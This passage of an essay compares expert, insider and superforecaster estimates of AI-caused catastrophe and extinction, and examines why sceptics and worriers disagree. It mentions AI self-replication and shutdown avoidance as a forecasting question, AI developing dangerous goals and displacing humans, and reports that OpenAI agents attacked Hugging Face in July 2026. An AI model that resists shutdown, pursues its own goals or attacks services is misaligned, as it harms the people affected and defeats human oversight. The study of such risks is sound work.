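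Individual warnings from inside AI companies, such as Hubinger's, have the same limitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on interviews with laboratory staff, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, which conducted the interviews, found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance at 1.1% by 2050.

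These people see unreleased systems, and a superforecaster who reads the news might miss warning signs that are obvious inside a laboratory. But despite their inside knowledge, the insiders' estimates differ by a factor of five.

The tournament's expert sample had a milder form of this bias. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. More than half of the experts dropped out, as did 19% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general.

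#### Panels have been too slow about AI

Expert panels have repeatedly expected less from AI than it delivered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an example from spring 2026. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

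AI researchers have also kept bringing their dates forward. The year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If their forecasts had used all the available evidence, later revisions should have been about as likely to push the date back as to bring it forward.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress probably underestimate its danger too, since the 2026 panel thought catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one. This is a good reason to go above the superforecasters' 0.38%, which predates ChatGPT, but not all the way to the safety leaders' 25%, because a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that people will cope with it.

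The panels agree much better on whether advanced AI is coming. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would accept that AI could outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than that, so the tree's 90% looks high and the 82% implied by the working estimates looks closer.

#### One disaster or eighteen

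Different panels can also contradict each other outright. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, who rated 24 separate dangers. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely:

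1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a lower threshold, an AI-driven event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that, if it happened, it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031.

Both panels could be right only if the 18 risks mostly describe the same few disasters. For instance, a cyberattack by a reckless company racing its rivals could count under dangerous capabilities, competition and cyberattacks. More likely, people who rate a long list of dangers one by one overestimate each one. This repeats the error of treating linked steps as independent, but here it makes the total too high.

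### Why sceptics and worriers disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. It brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried expert spent 31.

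Both groups were forecasting an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI that ruled over billions of living people would not count. The worriers' estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

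Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The two sides also don't expect very different things by 2030. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, knowing the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

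A question can be important to someone and still do little to settle the dispute. The institute gives the example of a worrier who starts at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%. A no, which is more likely, would raise it to 29.7%, a change of less than five points. The probability-weighted average is still 25%; otherwise she should already have changed her estimate.

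Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and worriers gave 88%. They disagreed about later branches of the tree. The worriers thought AI was more likely to develop dangerous goals and could more easily kill everyone, and they expected society to respond less well.

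The worriers also expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future much sooner, with a median date of 2045 compared with the sceptics' 2450. Yet the groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. So a large part of the gap between 20% and 0.12% comes from asking only about the worst outcomes and only about whether they happen by 2100. The six-outcome list uses the same deadline, so the disagreement about timing affects its estimates too.

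The institute traced some of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while worriers started from what humans did to large animals as they spread around the globe. This is the argument over reference classes again, and longer discussion is unlikely to end it. Worriers were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. A sceptic who distrusts such arguments would distrust the tree too, however carefully someone had filled it in.

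Sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is at least a partial example. Every human panel described here finished answering before those agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so these figures don't include any response to the attack. If the sceptics' estimates hardly rise in the next round, the gap will seem to come more from temperament than from a lack of evidence.

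### The missing question about merger

None of these panels asked how likely people are to merge with AI, and Metaculus forecasters had no such option. The 10% estimate for merger therefore has no outside check like those for extinction.

The closest question is the 2023 one about AI displacing humans as the main force in the world. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether this would include a future in which people slowly enhance themselves until they become artificial intelligences, and the wording doesn't settle it. One of the 59 safety leaders had a similar difficulty, and decided that a future wouldn't count as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human was gone. Someone who read the same question more literally might have counted it. Some of the probability that panels give to disempowerment may therefore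 belong to merger.

A panel could ask instead what share of the world's wealth in 2100 will belong to people who exist as software or have an AI connected directly to their brains. Wealth is an imperfect measure of power, but forecasters would all be answering the same question.
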